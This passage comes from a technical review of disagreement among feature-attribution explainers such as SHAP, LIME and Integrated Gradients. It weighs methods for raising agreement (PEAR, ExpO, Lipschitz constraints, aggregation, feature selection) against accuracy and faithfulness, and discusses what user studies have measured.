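A search for higher agreement at fixed accuracy can succeed only if agreement varies among models that predict equally well. The largest study of such models, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), measured something slightly different, the similarity between different models' SHAP attributions for the same input. It used 24 datasets and five models, four tree-based and one logistic regression, and kept only inputs on which the compared models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5.

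A further comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. This fits the linear and tree-based models well, but the explanations from two neural networks differed nearly as much as those from a network and a tree-based model. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had identical SHAP rankings, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that randomness in training does not affect explanations. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical. The models also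 differed in accuracy, with logistic regression averaging 79.2% and the tree-based models about 82%.

The variety among neural networks suggests that networks with similar predictions can be quite different functions. This is encouraging for a developer who wants explainers to agree, but explainers might still agree equally well on all of these networks. For example, if every network were a sum of separate feature effects, SHAP scores could vary widely between networks while SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly on each one.

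Müller and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ranked pairs of explainers by similarity, then compared the rankings between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When similarity was measured by the overlap of top features, the average Kendall's τ between rankings was between 0.63 and 0.67 on all four datasets. On the Dry Bean dataset, Gradient and Integrated Gradients were one of the most similar pairs for some networks and one of the least similar for others. The averages probably understate the variation, because they exclude correlations that were not statistically significant. With only ten pairs to rank, that removes every τ between about −0.5 and 0.5.

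The pairs of explainers that disagree most can change from one network to the next, even with the same data and architecture. A change in the order of the pairs does not show how much overall agreement varies, which a developer would need to know before searching for an equally accurate network with higher agreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the connection between training randomness, Rashomon sets and the agreement of explanations as "insufficiently understood".

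The simplest search would be to train 20 networks with different seeds, discard the less accurate ones, and keep the one with the highest agreement. If agreement follows a bell curve, the best of 20 networks is about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Matching PEAR's 23-point gain for SmoothGrad and LIME would therefore require a standard deviation of about 12 points between seeds, which seems unlikely. Varying the hyperparameters as well would give a wider choice of networks. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, the explanations of near-equal linear models change systematically with the strength of regularisation, so a developer could adjust it to choose among such models in a controlled way.

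PEAR can itself find such networks. On Bank Marketing, it raised agreement with no clear loss of accuracy up to λ = 0.5, so the Rashomon set for that dataset contains networks with more agreement than the ordinary network.

### Training for locally linear behaviour with ExpO

Four years before PEAR, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced a training method called ExpO. It adds a penalty to the loss for behaviour that a linear explanation cannot capture. For each training example x, the program samples m points x′ⱼ near x, fits a linear function g to the network's outputs at those points, and computes

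penalty = (1/m) Σⱼ (f(x′ⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ))²

This penalty measures fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation g fits the network around x. It is zero for a perfectly linear network. For the product x₁ · x₂, no linear function can fit the product of the two random displacements from x. If each displacement has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in Plumb and colleagues' experiments, the average penalty is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. A variant called 1D-Fidelity moves one random feature at a time, which takes less computation but cannot detect this interaction, because x₁ · x₂ is linear in each feature separately.

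Plumb and colleagues trained networks on seven regression datasets, 20 times each. The table shows six of the datasets and lists the ordinary network's result before the ExpO network's. Lower is better in both columns.

| Dataset | Examples | Squared error on test data | Misfit of LIME explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 392 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.041, 0.011 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.110, 0.079 |
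| Housing | 506 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.140, 0.057 |
| Music | 1,059 | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.112, 0.066 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.033, 0.0025 |
| MSD (song release years) | 515,345 | 0.583, 0.557 | 0.117, 0.029 |

On the remaining dataset, the relationship is almost linear, and both networks had errors near zero. On a hospital dataset, ExpO did not affect the accuracy of mortality predictions, though 1D-Fidelity slightly lowered it.

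These results are better than PEAR's, since the explanations improved while prediction error mostly stayed the same or fell. One likely reason is that a smoother network overfits less on a table with a few hundred rows. There are probably other reasons too, because the error also fell on MSD, which has half a million examples. But when Plumb and colleagues increased the penalty's weight on a breast cancer dataset beyond the value that was best for accuracy, the network became easier to explain and less accurate.

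"Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability", which introduced ExpO, measured how well LIME and a similar explainer, MAPLE, each fitted the network and how much their explanations changed between nearby inputs, but not whether explainers agreed with each other. ExpO should make LIME and SmoothGrad agree more when both sample points close to the input, because a network that is nearly linear in that region has nearly the same slopes throughout it. There is less reason to expect more agreement with Integrated Gradients or SHAP, which depend on the network's behaviour all the way to the reference input. Measuring PEAR's six agreement metrics on ExpO networks would show which pairs of explainers agree more.

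Plumb and colleagues also tested their networks with users, who tried to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by explanations. The 54 people in the final analysis needed 8.0 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.5 with the ordinary one.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs:

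|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ‖a − b‖

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compared 1-Lipschitz networks to ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They trained five networks of each kind, leaving out a different fifth of the images each time. They checked whether each explainer gave similar explanations for two networks when both were right about an image, and different ones when only one was right. On their scale from 0 to 1, the score for Gradient rose from 0.15 with ordinary networks to 0.81 with 1-Lipschitz networks, and Integrated Gradients rose from 0.11 to 0.60. Of the seven explainers, only Grad-CAM++ got worse, falling from 0.49 to 0.24.

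This is consistency of one explainer across networks, and Fel and colleagues did not measure agreement between explainers. Being 1-Lipschitz does not by itself make explainers agree. For example, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients rank the features of the function 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.8) + x₂ in opposite orders at (1, 1). Dividing the function by 3 makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves both rankings unchanged. Similarly, dividing all of a network's class scores by a large enough number makes each score 1-Lipschitz without changing any predicted class. Any gain in agreement would have to come from how the 1-Lipschitz constraint affects training.

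The evidence on accuracy is also imprecise. Fel and colleagues describe all the networks as comparable, at 78% plus or minus 4 points, but that range could include a substantial loss. A well-trained ResNet-18 usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much accuracy a stronger network would lose under the limit.

### Combining several explanations

Merging the outputs of several explainers leaves the network untouched, so its accuracy cannot change. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take a weighted average:

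combined attribution = ω₁φ₁ + ω₂φ₂ + … + ωₖφₖ

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the attributions from k explainers, and the weights ω are non-negative and sum to 1. The simplest choice is equal weights. Another method lowers a feature's score when the explainers disagree about it. Decker and colleagues choose the weights for each prediction to optimise a measure of quality, such as how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

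When explanations are judged by squared error, a weighted average of several explanations provably has an error no larger than the weighted average of their individual errors. Suppose the correct score for a feature is 0.5 and two explainers give 0.3 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The mean of the two scores is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.01. The improvement of 0.09 equals the variance of the two scores, so averaging helps most when explainers disagree. It would help less on a network trained to make explainers agree.

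On five image classifiers, the optimised weights produced more stable explanations than any single explainer. For VGG16, the average change in explanations under small perturbations was 0.424 with optimised weights, 0.515 with the best single explainer and 0.596 with equal weights.

But a combined attribution can be hard to interpret. For the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 3), Gradient gives x₁ 75% of the total importance and Integrated Gradients gives it 50%. Their average is 62.5%, which describes neither the slopes nor the contributions to the output.

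### Selecting features before training

If two features carry the same information, one explainer may attribute a prediction to the first and another to the second. Removing one of the features before training could prevent this with little loss of accuracy. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on systems that detect attacks on computer networks. They used six methods to select ten features, trained random forests and small neural networks on them, and compared the five features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest.

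The first experiments used synthetic data with known properties. When the added features were exact copies of existing ones, the best method for agreement was to group correlated features and keep one from each group. When the added features were new and informative, selecting ten features kept the overlap between LIME and SHAP roughly constant, while the overlap fell if the model used them all. But selecting ten lowered accuracy, because the discarded features were useful.

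Part of the difference in overlap is due to chance. Dietz and colleagues counted a feature as shared only if its sign matched. Two random lists of five would score 0.25 on average when drawn from ten features, and 0.05 when drawn from 55. Feature selection therefore raises measured agreement even if the explainers are no more alike than before.

Choosing ten features at random gave the best agreement on the order of the top features, but accuracy was much lower. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a random selection often leaves the model with only one useful feature, which both explainers then rank first.

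On three real datasets of network traffic, feature selection sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it, and the gains over using all features were modest. Removing duplicate features does not reduce disagreement that comes from interactions between the remaining features.

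## Whether greater agreement means better explanations

On California Housing, training with PEAR made explainers agree more but removed about half of the network's accuracy lead over a linear model. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how useful agreement is to people reading the explanations. Greater agreement does not necessarily make explanations more faithful, meaning more accurate about what the model does, because two explainers can give the same misleading scores.

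### The case for agreement as evidence

Schwarzschild and colleagues make the modest argument that if explainers agree, a user's conclusions depend less on which one they chose. Agreement also leaves less room for abuse. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that a dishonest developer can defend an unfair decision by choosing the most convenient explanation. For example, a lender whose network relied on a protected characteristic could run six explainers and publish the explanation that ranked that characteristic lowest, but this would not work if all six ranked it first.

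A more ambitious argument is that independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that two explainers each identify the most important of seven features correctly 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are spread evenly over the other six. If the mistakes are independent, both explainers are right 49% of the time, and both name the same wrong feature 1.5% of the time. When they agree, they are right 0.49/0.505 = 97% of the time. If the second explainer copies the first half of the time, this falls to 79%. If it always copies, it falls to 70%, the same as for one explainer alone.

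Real explainers can be nearly identical. *Order in the Court* reports a Kendall's τ of 0.97 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. The paper leaves such pairs out of its averages because the shared algorithm inflates agreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP have similar names and both approximate Shapley values, but their average τ over all models and tasks was only 0.28.

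PEAR's consensus loss compares Gradient with Integrated Gradients, which are both computed from slopes of the same function, so their increased agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. The increased agreement between LIME and SHAP is slightly better evidence because the loss used neither, but those two methods also work in much the same way.

*Order in the Court* goes further and recommends that nobody use agreement to judge explainers, partly because several rankings can be equally faithful summaries of one model. For example, Gradient and SHAP give different answers for the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 3), and both are right. The calculation above assumes a single correct answer, so it doesn't apply here.

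### How explainers can mislead together

Explanation methods can agree and still miss an important feature. For example, a function might equal 0.01 · x₂, plus 1 if x₁ is above −0.5. At the input (1, 1), with a reference input of (0, 0), Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all return (0, 0.01), giving x₁ no importance. But lowering x₁ below −0.5 would change the output by 1, a hundred times as much as a one-unit change in x₂.

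All four are calculated correctly, and they agree because none of them evaluates the function below the threshold. If x₁ follows a standard bell curve, about 31% of people are below the threshold, and SHAP with reference inputs drawn from the data would give x₁ a score of 0.31. A user who wanted to know why this person was accepted when others were rejected would need that version of SHAP.

Training a network to raise its agreement score can also make that score less informative. The explainers' formulas stay the same, so Gradient still returns the correct slopes of the trained network, and Bove and colleagues treat explainers defined by such formulas as faithful by design. But training can change the network's function where there are no data, without reducing accuracy. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attributions with negligible changes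 to the predictions. This result shows how little a network's predictions constrain its explanations, although PEAR is not an attack of this kind.

### PEAR's test with random features

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether PEAR achieves agreement by making explanations uninformative. They had no correct attributions to compare against, so they used the datasets with added random features, which cannot help prediction. The table gives the percentage of test examples for which an explainer ranked at least one random feature in its top five, first at λ = 0 and then at λ = 0.5. A random ranking would include one in the top five about 99% of the time.

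| Explainer | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4, 25.1 | 22.6, 21.2 | 11.8, 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1, 12.0 | 8.7, 20.4 | 16.0, 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 1.4 | 4.0, 1.7 |
| Gradient × Input | 43.2, 34.9 | 24.8, 25.9 | 15.8, 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.4 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.9 | 6.8, 3.1 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 18 cases, rose in five and stayed at zero in one. It improved most for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, from 43.1% to 0.1%. Gradient's rate was only 1.1% on the same ordinary networks, so SmoothGrad's noisy copies of the input probably fell in regions where the networks' slopes were erratic. Training for agreement seems to have smoothed those regions.

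All five increases were on California Housing. Four were small, but SHAP's rate more than doubled, from 8.7% to 20.4%, or about 600 more test examples. The choice of test examples can't explain an increase that large. Variation between training runs or SHAP's own sampling error still could, and the published rates have no error bars. California Housing is also the dataset on which the networks lost the largest share of their advantage over a linear model, so the developer may have given up the most there and received worse SHAP explanations.

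Schwarzschild and colleagues' conclusion that "the explanations are not corrupted by training with our loss" is too strong for SHAP on California Housing. The test does rule out the possibility that explanations became meaningless, because even 20.4% is far below 99%. It showed no sign of harm on Bank Marketing and Electricity.

The test also does not distinguish better explanations from a change in the network. It assumes that a network ignores random features, but a network can overfit and use them. An explainer that ranked a random feature highly would then be describing the network correctly. A lower rate at λ = 0.5 might therefore mean that the network relied less on noise, while the explainers were no more accurate than before. One could check this by shuffling the random columns and measuring how much the predictions changed.

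The test also can't detect wrong rankings among the useful features. Seven real features can be ordered above the random ones in 5,040 ways, all of which score a perfect 0%. Two explainers could agree on a reversed order, or get every sign wrong, and still pass. The test also misses some random features ranked above real ones, because it counts only those in the top five. A random feature has to outrank at least three of the seven real features to get there, so one in sixth place doesn't count.

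### Agreement between models and recovery of true effects

With simulated data, researchers know which features matter and can check the whole ranking. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) checked SHAP and LIME this way on 81 simulated datasets. They were worried that business researchers commonly treat explanations of a model as evidence about the real world, as about 42.5% of 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME did.

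For each dataset, they took ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. They ranked the features by average absolute score for each model, and measured the agreement between models as the average Spearman correlation between these rankings. They then tested whether datasets with more agreement also had explanations closer to the truth:

| | Correlation with recovering the order of importance | Correlation with recovering the direction of effects |
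|---|---|---|
| Agreement between SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Agreement between LIME rankings | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Agreement between explanations was therefore a good sign that they ranked features correctly by importance, but a poor guide to whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging whether the ranking was right, with correlations of 0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME. Wang and colleagues stress that even high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one dataset, nearly equal models ranked the same feature anywhere from first to eleventh out of twenty.

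This is the best evidence that agreement can indicate correctness, but Wang and colleagues compared different models using the same explainer, whereas PEAR compares different explainers on the same model. Suppose a table lists each person's salary twice, once in dollars and once in euros. One linear model might use only the dollar column and another only the euro column, with equal accuracy. Most explainers would agree about each model separately, but the two models would have different top features. Comparing explainers on either model would therefore miss the ambiguity that comparing the two models reveals.

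Their study also measured agreement that arose without training for it. If near-equal models converge on a ranking in this way, the data probably support few alternatives. A consensus loss could produce the same convergence for another reason. Suppose that the true outcome is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, with x₁ and x₂ independent and averaging zero, and that a strong penalty makes ten networks drop the product. All ten would then wrongly give x₁ and x₂ no importance. The networks would agree with one another, and the explainers could too. The explanations would be faithful to the networks but wrong about what determines the outcome.

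Wang and colleagues also found that a five-point increase in accuracy was associated with a 0.104 increase in how well SHAP recovered the direction of effects, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. If the same relationship held for PEAR, the 2.4 points of accuracy lost on California Housing at λ = 0.75 would lower the score by about 0.05. It may not hold, because their less accurate models differed in hyperparameters and amount of training data, and none of them was trained with a consensus loss. Still, people who use explanations to learn about the world, and not just about the model, have an extra reason to care about accuracy lost in exchange for agreement.

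### Why one faithfulness test cannot settle the question

It might seem simpler to measure faithfulness directly, before and after training for agreement. The difficulty is that researchers measure it in many ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight criteria, including these three:

- Infidelity compares the attribution with the actual change in the output when features change. Lower is better.
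- Sufficiency is the drop in the output when only the top features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the top features. Higher is better.

They construct a model with four on-off features and an output of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then score three explanations of the same output, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

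| Explanation | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is the best by one criterion. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of each single change, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. If training made all explainers converge on it, a researcher could report either perfect faithfulness, as measured by infidelity, or the worst result of the three, as measured by sufficiency.

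The conflict between the criteria depends on interactions between features. If the four effects added up, the explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) would be the best by all three criteria. Keeping its top two features would lose only 3, and removing them would lose 15. Pushing a network towards additive effects can therefore make explanations less ambiguous as well as more similar, which is a benefit to weigh against any loss of accuracy.

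Criteria also conflict in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, compared how different faithfulness metrics ranked explainers. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another, but two did not correlate with any of the others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or utilisation alone would lower the score by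 the full 4. If the lender had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

An explainer that removed one factor at a time would list credit history and utilisation instead. A consensus loss could make the two lists agree by weakening the interaction, but the predictions might become less accurate. It seems better to first decide what the notice should tell the applicant, which would resolve the conflict without changing the model.

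### When combining explanations resolves disagreement

A developer could also leave the network unchanged and treat each explainer's ranking as a vote. The theory behind many voting methods assumes that each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, with large errors exponentially rarer than small ones. Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested this idea with ten explainers on image classifiers in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. They ranked image patches by importance, masked the top 20, and measured the classifier's remaining performance. Lower performance indicates a better ranking, because masking the most important patches should do more damage.

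For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the best single explainer scored 0.34, where lower is better. Every combination of all ten explainers scored worse, between 0.35 and 0.39. When Xu and colleagues combined only a subset of explanations whose spread matched the assumed pattern of noise, the scores improved to between 0.30 and 0.32. On a related measure, however, none of the combinations beat the best single explainer on ImageNet.

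The result suggests that voting helps when explainers' errors are scattered around a common answer, but this doesn't justify voting among explainers that measure different things. Xu and colleagues found that dependence between explanations mattered little. When they trained models on separate parts of the data to make the explanations more independent, the combined explanations were no better.

However, nobody knows the true ranking, so their check uses the combined ranking instead. Explainers with the same bias would cluster around a wrong ranking and could still pass the check. The same problem would affect a network trained for agreement, because its explanations would cluster more tightly whether or not they were correct.

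### What user studies have measured

No published user study appears to have tested whether people make better decisions with a high-agreement network.

In the closest experiment, by Plumb and colleagues, participants needed fewer steps to raise a predicted house price when explanations fitted the network better. Of the 54 participants, 28 found the specially trained network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. The researchers hid the feature names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of houses. A simple program that followed the explanations also finished faster, so the explanations were probably more informative. But participants saw only one explainer, so the study did not test the effect of agreement. Participants were also asked to change the model's prediction rather than judge whether it was right.

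Lost accuracy may also matter to users. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study with 327 participants, the system's accuracy affected trust more than anything else. With a moderately accurate system, unfaithful explanations reduced trust, but faithful ones did not. Users might not notice a loss of one or two points of accuracy. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success, because people can trust a bad model.

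Agreement could make some decisions worse. When Krishna and colleagues asked participants to choose between conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons given were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. A high-agreement network prevents people from choosing this way, but it also removes the conflicts that would give them a reason to investigate further. They may stop looking when two explanations match, even if both are misleading.

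An experiment could test both effects by planting a known flaw in some networks, such as reliance on a column that would not be available in real use. One group of participants would work with networks trained with λ = 0, and another with networks trained with λ = 0.5. Participants would see two explanations of each prediction and decide whether to accept the prediction. The researchers would count how many flawed networks each group caught and how many correct predictions it rejected.
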